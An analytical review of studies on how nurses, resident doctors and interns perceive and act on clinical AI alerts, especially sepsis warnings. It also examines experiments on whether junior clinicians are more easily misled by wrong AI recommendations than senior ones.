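Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues interviewed five nurses and five resident doctors at the University of Illinois hospital in late 2023 for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (2024). All ten had recently dealt with alerts from Epic's sepsis model, a form of logistic regression trained on about 405,000 patient encounters. The researchers rated each person's overall view as positive, neutral or negative, and broke the results down in three ways.

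| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Resident doctors | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Two years in practice or less | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| More than two years | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dealt with the alert once a day or less | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Several times a day or more | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The nurses' more favorable views could be due to chance. If the six positive views had fallen at random among the ten people, nurses would have held at least four of them 26% of the time. The difference by years in practice is even weaker evidence. Four of the six newer clinicians were positive, compared with two of the four longer-serving ones, and one more positive view among the longer-serving clinicians would have reversed the order. There is therefore very little evidence for the researchers' remark that experienced clinicians tended to be less positive.

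Opinions of the alert differed most by how often people saw it. Everyone who saw it once a day or less liked it, but only one of the five who saw it more often did. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in twenty. That is suggestive, but this was the most striking of three comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely. The published tables also don't show whether the frequent users were mostly doctors. If they were, the apparent difference between the professions could be due to how many alerts each person received.

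Ten interviews are more useful for learning why people dislike an alert than for counting how many do. Staff said that constant alerts added to stress in the ICU and that there were predictable false alarms after surgery. They also couldn't reopen the alert window after closing it, so a nurse who dismissed the message and then phoned a doctor could no longer refer to it on the screen.

### The Emory survey

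Darla and colleagues did not settle how the two professions compare in intensive care, although 39 of their 57 survey respondents worked there. Trust in AI recommendations fell from 75% for a stable ward patient to 44% for a critically ill ICU patient. It was just as low for an emergency patient without a diagnosis, and 47% for a ward patient who was getting worse. The three lower figures did not differ significantly from one another. The patient's instability therefore lowered trust, and the ICU setting seems to have added little.

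The survey was too small to show whether nurses and physicians differed in trust. It included 12 nurses and 8 intensivists (attendings who specialise in intensive care). If nine of the nurses and only three of the intensivists had trusted a tool, the difference (75% against 38%) would still not have been statistically significant. The researchers write in their discussion that trust varies by role, but the comparison they tested between roles was of previous AI use, and they treat that result as exploratory.

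Both groups wanted help with image interpretation, but the nurses' other first choices were predicting deterioration and sepsis, while the intensivists preferred help choosing antibiotics. The groups were small, but these preferences fit their jobs. A nurse can act on a warning that a patient will get worse by watching more closely and calling someone, while an intensivist who already suspects sepsis still has to choose a drug.

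The six nurses and five prescribers interviewed seem to have agreed when the researchers showed them mock alerts. The alerts came from a trial of intravenous fluids and recommended replacing saline with a different solution. One version asked the clinician to accept or reject the change, while the other made the change automatically but let the clinician cancel it. Ten of the eleven preferred to be asked, including at least five nurses and four prescribers. Seven preferred a version that gave the reasoning and a link to the evidence, and eight preferred one that didn't mention AI.

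Each pair of mock-ups differed in several ways, and several of the researchers work on the trial, so these preferences are at best a starting point for design. Darla and colleagues point out that the alerts people prefer may work less well, because a busy clinician can easily miss an optional one. Mayo's unanswered icons are a good example.

Survey respondents trusted AI least for the sickest patients. However, when five prescribers worked through an imaginary case of septic shock, they were sceptical of AI advice on routine steps, such as the first fluids. They were more open to it on harder choices, such as which drug to use to raise the blood pressure, provided they trusted the data. Perhaps clinicians most want a second opinion from AI on difficult cases, even though they are also least willing to rely on it there.

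### What each of them already knows

One explanation for the disagreement is that nurses and physicians have different information when an alert arrives. If so, those who already knew about the problem should find the alert least helpful.

The Philadelphia figures partly support this, since many more providers than nurses thought the patient already had sepsis. If nobody who thought so found the alert helpful, and the other nurses and providers found it helpful equally often, the nurses' 42% would imply a rate of 48% among those others. At that rate, 29% of all providers should have called the alert helpful, but only 16% did. Even under these generous assumptions, prior belief explains only about half of the gap between nurses and providers.

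Nurses sometimes already know that a patient is deteriorating, which helps explain why the gap between their judgments and physicians' varies. *Nursing implications of an early warning system implemented to reduce adverse events* describes focus groups with 227 bedside nurses on six hospital units, a year after their hospital introduced a warning system. The nurses said they were usually aware of a patient's deterioration before the alert came, and that most alerts were false. Physicians elsewhere say much the same. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians responding to sepsis pop-ups rarely found them accurate or learned anything new from them.

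Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022), in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, interviewed six nurses and nine prescribers at Penn, nearly all under 35 and most from wards. Some nurses argued that prescribers need alerts more than nurses do. One observed that at night prescribers "sometimes never actually even see the patient with their own eyes". Yet providers valued EWS 2.0 less than nurses did, the opposite of what we would expect from that argument. The nurse is surely right about who sees the patient. But a prescriber who has ordered cultures and is waiting for the results may already know about the suspected infection, even without having been in the room since morning, and a sepsis alert only repeats that information.

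An ICU bedside nurse knows more about how the patient looks than a ward nurse could, and prescribers are usually close by, so both have less use for an alert that only reports deterioration. Physicians may also learn more from the nurse than from the software. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024), doctors in Brisbane said they gave more weight to hearing that a nurse was worried than to seeing the patient's score.

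### What each of them can do about it

Blythe and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in 2022 and 2023 about Q-ADDS, a score that uses fixed rules to convert one set of vital signs into a number from 0 to 8 or more. At higher scores, the hospital requires the nurse to examine the patient and notify a doctor or call the emergency team. The doctors found the scores arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of a specific event, such as respiratory failure. Nurses cared more about being told how to respond. A senior nurse said that few clinicians, and certainly few beginners, think in probabilities.

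These wishes follow from each group's tasks. A doctor can use a probability to weigh a treatment's risks against its benefits, but a nurse deciding whether to phone someone needs more than a figure of 31%. However, the nurses in this sample were generally more experienced than the doctors, so the differences between the groups may reflect seniority as well as profession.

An alert can also give a nurse leverage with the medical team. One of the nurses Silvestri and colleagues interviewed recalled that an earlier Penn alert required a member of the team to come to the bedside at once and make a plan. The nurse no longer had to argue that the patient was sick enough to justify the visit. Physicians gain nothing comparable, which may explain some of the Philadelphia gap that prior belief does not. This would also fit the San Diego result, since emergency nurses often work within speaking distance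 of the physician and have less need for an alert to summon one.

Having an alert or score to support a request seems to matter to anyone low in the hierarchy, though. In Brisbane, junior staff liked having a score to cite when they asked a senior for help. The nurse in Philadelphia also thought that nurses still had no trouble pressing for blood cultures and other tests after the hospital withdrew the alert.

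An alert gives nurses little leverage on the phone if they can't say why it fired, as one of the Chicago nurses found and the Sepsis Watch nurses had earlier told Sandhu and colleagues. Experienced nurses in Brisbane had also seen colleagues hold back from calling the emergency team about a patient who worried them because the score was still below the threshold. One had to keep reminding staff that they were allowed to call anyway.

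Calling a prescriber does not guarantee treatment either. In the Michigan ICU, 59% of nurses complained of delays while the first provider they reached consulted a fellow or attending, and 70% complained of slow orders. About half of the providers said they needed to consult a fellow or attending before changing the plan. A second-year resident may not have the authority to change it alone, even though the consultation looks like a delay to the nurse.

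### Who pays for a false alert

Most of the Michigan nurses spoke well of the alert process, even though they filled in about twenty forms for every huddle a provider had to attend. This suggests that people don't judge alerts mainly by how much work the false ones create for them. If they did, the nurses should have been more critical than the providers.

Most of the praise, however, was for the huddle, and nurses had less patience with the alert itself. About half of all alerts were repeats, some of which occurred because a nurse had put off the form or closed it unfinished. Between 12% and 15% followed routine care such as suctioning or chest physiotherapy. In one case, a vibrating vest used to loosen mucus in the lungs produced a heart rate reading of 531, which a respiratory therapist confirmed in the record. The form also gave nurses no way to report that the team was already treating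 the child for sepsis. Surveying nurses only on whether the alert system is worthwhile will mix their opinions of the form with their opinions of the huddle it may lead to.

The nurses in the focus groups talked more about the drawbacks. They complained that the system interrupted them, took time from other work, and undervalued their own skill at noticing a patient's decline.

Alerts often burden physicians with phone calls. A junior doctor in Brisbane described a patient whose systolic pressure was normally 95, without symptoms. When it fell to 89, just under the alert threshold, the nurse had to call the doctor in the middle of the night, though the doctor learned nothing useful from the call. The larger of the two Brisbane hospitals generated about 150,000 such alerts in 2019, or roughly 400 a day.

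That arrangement is bad for both nurses and doctors, and opinion about it did not divide neatly by profession. Two nurses and one doctor thought the rules gave nurses too little discretion and caused a lot of unnecessary work. Three other doctors warned against relaxing the criteria for calling the emergency team, saying that a patient at risk needs frequent checks even when the score stays the same.

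## How do interns and residents use alerts?

A nurse who passes on an alert usually calls an intern or a resident, who can write orders but often has to check with a senior first. Trainees at one American hospital mostly disliked their sepsis alert, while nurses and consultants in England thought such alerts were especially useful to juniors, and both views could be right.

### Between the nurse and the attending

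ACGME's *Internal Medicine* (2026), the accreditation rules for American residencies in that specialty, requires residents to write all orders for their hospital patients under the attending's supervision. If another attending or a visiting specialist orders something for one of those patients, they have to tell the resident promptly. So even when a senior physician decides how to respond to an alert, a trainee usually has to write the order.

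The same rules limit an intern to ten patients at a time and five new ones on an admitting day, plus two transfers. A second- or third-year resident may cover up to 14 patients when supervising one intern, and up to 20 when supervising more. These limits apply to hospital work in general, and ICU loads can be much lower. At Greenwich Hospital in Connecticut, according to its *Inpatient Medicine*, an ICU intern has two to four patients on average and never more than five, while one senior resident oversees everyone in the unit.

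Suppose such an intern works 20 shifts in a month and cares for three patients per shift, in a unit that runs the hypothetical model described earlier. The intern would see about eight alerts that month, two of them correct, and one intern in seven would see no correct alerts. A senior resident overseeing twelve patients would see about 31 alerts, eight of them correct. ACGME requires only two to six months of critical care in the three years of training, so some residents will see perhaps 40 ICU alerts before they finish.

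Trainees also have less freedom to act on an alert than their power to write orders suggests. ACGME expects closer supervision when a case is complex or urgent, and an ICU alert concerns a patient who may be about to get worse. The intern has to decide whether to go to the bedside, whether to send tests and whether to wake someone. Calling unnecessarily may make the intern look inexperienced, but failing to call when help is needed may harm the patient. Less experienced physicians seem more inclined to ask. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues found that juniors in a simulated ICU wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28% (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025).

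A hospital can also send alerts without including trainees. At Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, a deep learning model that predicts cardiac arrest on general wards texts the attending and the nurse station at the same time. The hospital introduced it in November 2023, three months before a mass resignation of the country's residents. Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, studied the year after the resignation. Physicians moved the patient to an ICU, consulted a specialist or agreed on limits to treatment for 489 of the 830 patients with an alert. Physicians can evidently respond to alerts when few residents are working. But the researchers didn't compare that year with the three months before it, so we can't tell what the residents would have added.

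### What trainees at Penn State thought

*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a March 2022 survey at Penn State's teaching hospital in Hershey, Pennsylvania. The survey went by email to all 673 residents and fellows, and 92 replied, including 24 interns. The 80 respondents who knew of the hospital's sepsis alert answered questions about it.

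The alert used a fixed rule to check adult patients for signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate, and for signs of severe sepsis or shock. A pop-up appeared every time a provider opened the chart of a patient who met the criteria. The provider could go straight to the chart, record why the patient didn't need sepsis treatment, or open an "advisor" that showed recent results and allergies and offered suitable antibiotics to order.

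| Answer | Trainees (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Found the alert helpful | 18 (22.5%) |
| Reported too many alerts, causing fatigue | 50 (62.5%) |
| Did not know how to suppress the alert | 36 (45%) |
| Also heard about the alert from nurses | 27 (34%) |
| Found the advisor helpful | 33 (41%) |
| Had ever used the advisor | 9 (11%) |

Trainees could have avoided some of this irritation by recording a reason or signing orders in the advisor, which would have silenced the alert for a while, but the window didn't show this. The listed reasons included a non-infectious cause, recent surgery and a plan for comfort care, but not that the patient was already on treatment, so an intern who had started antibiotics an hour earlier had no accurate reason to choose. If three of an intern's ten patients met the criteria and the intern opened each chart five times a day, the intern would see 15 pop-ups about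 three patients and might then get a nurse's call about one of them.

Hijjawi and Ssentongo asked the 67 trainees who found at least one of the two tools unhelpful why they felt that way. Fifty said that alerts appeared for patients without sepsis, 46 said that the patient was already on treatment, and 34 said that alerts popped up at the wrong moment, when they opened a chart. Fifty-nine of the 67 (88%) supported the hospital's plan to switch the alert off temporarily. The 13 people who liked both tools were not asked about the plan, but if all of them had opposed it, support would still have been 74%.

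Most of them wanted a better alert, though. Only 21 of the 67 asked the hospital to remove both tools for good, while 27 wanted a notice that didn't interrupt them. Just over half of all 92 respondents thought a well-designed tool could improve care. A quieter notice might go unanswered, as most of Mayo's on-screen icons did. The answers about the advisor also call for some caution, since at least 24 of the 33 people who called it helpful had never used it.

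The survey can't show how common these opinions were, because only 13.7% of the trainees replied, and annoyed trainees may have been more likely to. The 62 who found the alert unhelpful make up 9% of the hospital's trainees. Seventeen respondents worked in pediatrics, where an alert for adults would rarely appear. The researchers didn't separate experiences in the ICU from those elsewhere, or compare answers by year of training. American interns usually start in the summer, so most of the interns had been working for about eight months, and the survey missed their first weeks, when an alert might help most. The complaints about interruption and repetition would probably apply to a machine-learning model's alerts too, if a hospital delivered them the same way.

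### What seniors and nurses in England thought juniors gained

Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues (2024) give a more favorable account in *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*. They interviewed 22 staff at three English hospital organisations between November 2022 and July 2023, and watched staff at work in two of them. The alerts at all three used fixed rules. The researchers write that when an alert fired, less senior staff felt more confident to investigate why, start the sepsis protocol and escalate to a senior colleague.

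But none of the 22 participants was a junior doctor, the usual British term at the time for any doctor below consultant. Thirteen were nurses and nine were consultants. The researchers tried to recruit junior doctors, but none volunteered during a period of heavy workloads and strikes. Any junior staff who described their own experience must therefore have been nurses.

An ICU consultant remembered running for help as a junior when a patient was actually fine, and thought that for someone at that stage, "having some hard parameters to hang your hat on is really helpful." An outreach nurse, the British counterpart of a rapid response nurse, expected the alert to help juniors ask for help because they couldn't ignore it.

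This evidence about junior doctors is second-hand, but it has some value because consultants were once juniors themselves and they receive the calls. The Duke attendings interviewed by Sandhu and colleagues likewise thought Sepsis Watch would suit residents better than themselves. Still, it's easy to recommend a tool for somebody else, and a consultant who last worked as a junior years ago may underestimate how tiresome repeated pop-ups become over a day.

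Staff in the English study saw less value in alerts in ICUs and resuscitation areas, where they said sepsis is common, there are more senior staff per patient, and nurses record vital signs more often. An ICU intern may therefore gain less from an alert than a ward intern, because a fellow or attending may have examined the patient within the past hour. This reasoning is weaker at night, when fewer senior physicians are in the building.

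### Why an unpopular alert can still help

Trainees rate an alert with all of its interruptions in mind, whereas seniors may be thinking of the few patients a junior was unsure about. For example, an intern might see 60 pop-ups in a month, of which 57 concern patients who are already on treatment or have no infection, and three prompt the intern to call a resident sooner. The intern could fairly call the alert unhelpful and tiring, while the resident who took those three calls could fairly call it useful.

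Interns and residents can also cite an alert to support a request for help, as junior staff in Brisbane did with the score. This could work even if most alerts are false, but mentioning an alert probably won't add much to the call once the senior physician has learned that it is nearly always wrong.

How a hospital introduces and maintains an alert also seems to matter. Penn State's alert and the one at Lazzarino and colleagues' third site both derive from the St. John sepsis algorithm, a commercial design, and pop up when someone opens a chart. The third site, an English hospital, had spent years reducing its pop-ups, gave prescribers and other staff different response options, and held weekly meetings where staff of all ranks discussed how the alert should work. The researchers thought its staff used the alert well, even though they still found the software awkward. At the second site,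 also in England, which had the same records software but a different sepsis rule, a consultant and several nurses complained of alert fatigue. The study included no junior doctors from either English site, so we don't know whether the third site's trainees were happier with their alert than Penn State's were.

Sears and colleagues asked 31 residents and eight nurse practitioners in the Michigan pediatric ICU how confident they were in diagnosing sepsis and septic shock. More than half were only "somewhat confident" about sepsis, and about the same share said so of septic shock. Yet most said that the bedside huddle usually came after the team had recognised the problem. "The team" may have meant a fellow or an experienced nurse, so a resident could have been among the last to realise. An alert that comes after a senior has made the diagnosis can't do much to give a resident the confidence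 to speak up.

### Does an alert teach recognition or replace it?

Interns learn to recognise a deteriorating patient largely by examining patients, making a judgment and finding out whether it was right. An alert could help by drawing attention to a pattern the intern had missed, especially if it displays the measurements it is based on, but it could also take away the chance to notice the pattern unaided.

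*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025) reports interviews with clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Some thought the software could teach students and early-career doctors by highlighting the part of the tracing behind a diagnosis. Others feared that doctors who simply received a diagnosis would "stop practising interpretation".

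*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) separates the possible harm into three kinds:

- Deskilling is the loss of an ability someone already has. A resident who used to check whether a patient's hands were cold, an early sign of shock, might stop because the software usually gives a warning.
- Never-skilling is the failure to develop the ability at all. An intern who has always worked with the alert might never learn to check.
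- Mis-skilling is learning the wrong lesson. After enough false alerts, an intern might come to treat every fast heart rate after surgery as sepsis.

Worries about trainees mostly concern never-skilling, which means failing to acquire skills in the first place. *Ontological deskilling* (2026) attributes this to fewer opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (2026), an opinion paper that is otherwise hopeful about AI, accepts that heavy reliance may be especially harmful early in a career. *Deskilling dilemma* (2026) adds that trainees often know the technology better than the faculty who supervise their use of it, so a senior may not notice the problem. One of the English outreach nurses similarly worried that junior nurses might fixate on the score and forget basic skills.

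An intern with three patients over 20 shifts would meet two or three crises in the month, and the invented model would flag four in five of them. If the alert always came before the intern had noticed anything, the intern would have a chance to recognise a crisis unaided about once every two months, compared with more than twice a month without the alert. If the alert came late, as the Michigan huddles usually did, the intern would lose no practice but would also learn little from it. The intern can therefore learn the most from an early, accurate alert, but also loses the most practice to it. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the intern examines the patient and works out why the alert fired, or just orders the standard tests.

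*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also draws on the expertise reversal effect from education research, in which guidance that helps a beginner becomes redundant or distracting once the learner knows the subject. If this applies to alerts, interns should value them more in their first month than in their ninth. The Penn State results would fit that pattern, but they would fit equally well if the alert were just bad. Expertise also varies by condition, so a third-year resident who needs no help with pneumonia may still need it with a rare complication of liver failure.

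Very little of this has been tested directly. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review that searched four databases in July and August 2026, found one study that measured clinicians' unaided skill after routine use of AI. The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that had introduced software to detect polyps during colonoscopy. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without it in the three months after.

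That is a worrying drop, but there was no comparison group, and a change in the patients or the season could explain some of it. The drop was also in experts who already had the skill, so it is weak evidence about whether beginners would fail to learn. Polyp software marks images throughout a procedure, while an ICU intern might see an alert every two or three shifts, so the alerts could affect habits quite differently.

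The review found no direct test of never-skilling, in which trainees fail to develop a skill because they rely on alerts. The claim that alerts teach trainees what to look for also rests on opinion. Researchers have tested whether physicians follow wrong advice while it is in front of them, but those tests don't show mis-skilling, in which physicians learn the mistake and repeat it with the next patient.

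### Interns disappear into the averages

Studies of alerts and related tools rarely include interns, and those that do tend to count them with other trainees.

| Study | Physicians in training | Interns | Separate results for interns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijjawi and Ssentongo | 92 residents and fellows | 24 | No |
| Sears and colleagues | 31 residents | None identified | No |
| Harrison and colleagues | 2 residents, 2 fellows | None | No |
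| Lazzarino and colleagues | None | None | No |
| Festor and colleagues | Senior house officers and registrars | None | No |

Pooling interns with more senior trainees can hide a large difference between them. Suppose all 24 Penn State interns knew the alert and half of them found it helpful. The overall figure would still be 22.5% if only 6 of the other 56 trainees, or 11%, agreed. It would also be 22.5% if no interns and about a third of the more senior trainees found the alert helpful. A hospital deciding whether to send alerts to interns would draw opposite conclusions from these two cases.

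*Preparing tomorrow's physicians for AI-driven healthcare* (2026), a survey of general attitudes to AI, reports that 7 of 11 interns and 98 of 126 residents agreed that AI could improve diagnostic accuracy. With so few interns, the separate figures don't help much, because the true share of interns who agree could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%. "Intern" may also mean something different in this survey, since in some countries it refers to a year of training before residency.

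Researchers can compare trainees by year. *Can Simulation Measure Differences in Task-Switching Ability* (2016) tested 30 interns, 32 second-year residents and 29 third-year residents in emergency medicine on the same simulated cases. Ninety percent of the interns managed a patient with septic shock properly, as did all of the second-years and 97% of the third-years, differences small enough to be due to chance. The simulation had no predictive alert, but researchers could run a similar one and give half of each year group an alert.

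## Are junior physicians more easily misled by a wrong recommendation?

In most experiments, wrong advice from a computer harms beginners' decisions more than experts'. The gap looks smaller in intensive care. In a simulation at Imperial College London, junior physicians rejected dangerous treatment advice nearly as often as senior ones and asked for help far more often.

### The Imperial simulation

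Festor and colleagues recruited 38 physicians who had worked in an adult ICU for at least two months. They classed those with less than five years of ICU experience as junior, which gives about 17 juniors, none of them interns, and 21 seniors.

Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis, one after another. The room had a mannequin to examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a bedside nurse played by a member of the research team. Each case followed the same steps:

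1. The physician assessed the patient, chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline (a drug that raises blood pressure) for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. Seniors could ask for a second opinion.
2. A screen displayed the doses recommended by an AI tool, with explanations.
3. The physician could change the doses and again ask for an opinion.
4. The physician said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically.

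The researchers invented the recommendations and told the physicians that the tool had done well on past patients' records but had not yet been tested on new patients. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe, to establish some trust. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a sharp increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose infected heart valves were leaking. The study had 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice.

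| | Juniors (95% interval) | Seniors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the unsafe advice | 79% (65–93) | 83% (71–95) |
| Stopped it or asked for a second opinion | 94% (86–100) | 91% (81–100) |
| Asked for a second opinion | 70% (62–78) | 28% (20–36) |

In the first row, the juniors stopped roughly 27 of 34 unsafe recommendations and the seniors roughly 35 of 42, so each group failed to stop about seven. The juniors asked for help with about five of their seven, and the seniors with about three of theirs.

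Festor and colleagues describe the difference in the first row as a non-significant trend and report a p-value of 0.11. That doesn't fit their own standard errors, which are 7 points for juniors and 6 for seniors. A standard test divides the difference by its combined standard error:

*z* = (83 − 79) ÷ √(7² + 6²) ≈ 0.43

This gives a p-value of about 0.66, meaning that if juniors and seniors were equally good at stopping unsafe advice, a difference at least this large would still occur about two times in three. The same calculation for the second row gives about 0.64, whereas the paper reports 0.12. Neither difference is significant, so the paper's conclusion still holds, but there isn't really a trend either.

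The experiment was also too small to show that juniors and seniors are equally good at stopping unsafe advice. The data are compatible with seniors stopping as much as 22 percentage points more of it than juniors, or juniors stopping as much as 14 points more than seniors. That range is probably too narrow, because each physician faced two unsafe recommendations and one person's two decisions are likely to be similar.

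The difference in requests for help, however, is far too large to be due to chance. The 70% and 28% seem to cover all 228 trials, because together they average about 47%, whereas physicians asked for help in 57% of the trials with unsafe advice. So juniors often asked for help when the advice was safe too. But requests did depend on the quality of the advice. Across both groups, physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, 57% after seeing unsafe advice and 36% after seeing safe advice.

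Counting a request for senior help as a success assumes that the senior would have rejected the unsafe advice. If the seniors consulted were right 83% of the time, like those in the experiment, juniors would still have avoided about 92% of the unsafe recommendations, instead of 94%. However, physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so part of their success with the unsafe ones may have come from a general wariness of the tool.

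### The nurse who argued back

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse challenged the physician's decision. The nurse had three attempts and followed a script that mentioned the technology's benefits and limits and the legal position. A physician who had stopped the dangerous dose therefore heard a colleague argue for it.

Thirty-six of the 38 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, changed their minds and accepted the unsafe recommendation. This fits the idea that juniors are easier to sway, but two people chosen at random from the 38 would both be junior about one time in five. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the points the nurse raised might have protected them.

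Unlike the scripted colleague in the experiment, a real ICU nurse would seldom argue for a dangerous dose and is more likely to object to one. ICU nurses usually adjust noradrenaline doses themselves, so they have practical experience of how patients respond, which a junior physician may lack. The experiment shows that a colleague can occasionally persuade a physician to follow bad advice, but it was not designed to measure how often a nurse would prevent this.

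### How far advice moves a dose

A physician can refuse a recommendation and still be influenced by it. To measure this, the Imperial team used a formula from Yaniv and colleagues' work on how people take advice:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

Suppose a resident plans to give fluid at 100 ml/h, the AI recommends 200, and the resident settles on 140. The influence is (140 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100) = 0.4, so the resident moved 40% of the way towards the advice. A value of 0 means the resident ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it entirely.

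Influence doesn't measure whether the resident was right to change the plan. An influence of 0.4 is good if the patient needed more fluid but bad if the patient's lungs were already filling up. The value can also be extreme when the advice is close to the original plan. If the AI had recommended 110 ml/h and the resident had gone to 130 for some other reason, the influence would have been 3.

Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of the Imperial trials. Festor and colleagues found that influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, which seems odd given how often physicians stopped unsafe advice. The average doses help explain this result. After unsafe advice, noradrenaline doses shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a companion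 paper on 19 of the 38 physicians, reports that the final doses were still 0.30 away from the unsafe advice. For safe advice, the shift was 0.01 and the remaining distance was 0.04. If the shifts were towards the advice, physicians moved about a fifth of the way in both cases.

This estimate is rough because the two averages come from overlapping but different groups. The averages also don't show whether many physicians moved slightly towards a dangerous dose or a few moved most of the way. The second seems at least partly true, since the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to be the ones who asked for a second opinion.

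In an earlier experiment, the team had found no sign that more experienced doctors were less influenced by the AI. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 ICU doctors the same kind of dosing task on a computer. Years of clinical experience explained less than 1% of the variation in how close a doctor's dose was to the AI's. For noradrenaline and similar drugs, more experienced doctors chose doses very slightly closer to the AI's. But the experiment didn't compare right advice with wrong advice, so it can't show whether experienced doctors were better at choosing when to follow the AI.

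### Explanations did not seem to rescue anyone

Developers often hope that an explanation will help a physician to spot a bad recommendation. The Imperial screen displayed four at once:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five measurements that had counted most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the tool

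The 19 physicians in the companion paper wore glasses that recorded where they looked. They fixed their gaze on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. They fixated on each explanation about 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that was not significant.

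These results don't establish that physicians ignored the explanations when they needed them most. The sample was too small to detect a moderate increase, and the researchers used identical explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so reading them more carefully might not have helped much. Only six of the 19 were seniors, which also makes the data a poor basis for comparing seniors with juniors.

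Physicians did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient more after unsafe advice either. But they had just assessed the patient and may not have needed more evidence to see that a dose was absurd. They later rated the explanations as fairly useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations. An explanation might have helped Duke's rapid response nurses persuade physicians on the phone, but it is much less clear whether one would also help a physician catch an error.

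### Larger gaps outside intensive care

Experiments in other specialties have found that wrong advice can do much more damage, though the effect of experience varies.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI tool suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

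In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 physicians and medical students in Sweden. Participants classified each image as a normal ear, an acute infection or fluid behind the eardrum, first unaided and then with an invented AI diagnosis. The AI diagnosis was wrong for three images.

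Twenty radiology residents in Ankara read 15 written breast-imaging cases in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Each case came with a percentage risk of cancer, supposedly from an AI, and the residents chose what to do next. For each case, half the residents saw a correct percentage and the other half saw a wrong one. The ten advanced residents were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a breast-imaging rotation.

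The comparison figures below come from other mammograms with correct advice in the first experiment, the same images without advice in the second, and the same cases with correct advice in the third.

| Group | Comparison accuracy | Accuracy with wrong advice | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mammograms** | | | |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
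| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| **Eardrums** | | | |
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Physicians, 5 years or less | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Physicians, 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| Physicians, 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |
| **Breast-imaging decisions** | | | |
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.3 |

In the mammography experiment, the three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was right, so the difference in their accuracy when it was wrong probably reflects how readily they followed it. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged over 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong advice wrong. Dratsch told RSNA this was surprising. The tool was wrong 30% of the time in the main set, and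 readers might behave differently with one that rarely fails. *Augmentation or erosion* accordingly treats findings from simulated reading experiments as a reason for further research, not as proof.

The eardrum results are different. The most experienced physicians were 19 points more accurate than the students when the advice was wrong, but they were already 21 points more accurate without advice. They knew more about ears, but these figures show little sign that they were better at resisting wrong advice.

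Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced group. Their measure of automation bias was 0.9 for that group and 1.4 for the students, and they take values above 1 to show that the AI is misleading people. The measure seems to be the number of correct diagnoses that people abandoned after wrong advice, divided by the number they kept. Participants as a whole abandoned 174 and kept 148, which gives the reported overall value of 1.2. On that reading, experienced physicians gave up about 47% of their correct diagnoses after wrong advice, compared with 58% for students. Experience helped a little, but wrong suggestions still misled the experienced physicians. These percentages are only rough, because just three images came with wrong suggestions and all three were harder than average.

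The difference by experience was by far the largest among the Ankara residents. Wrong percentages barely affected the advanced residents' decisions but made the early-stage residents' decisions much worse. Median confidence in the wrong percentages was 3 out of 5 among early-stage residents and 1 among advanced residents. Each group had only ten people, who answered an online form without supervision, but the result suggests that a few years can matter a great deal if they include training in the task.

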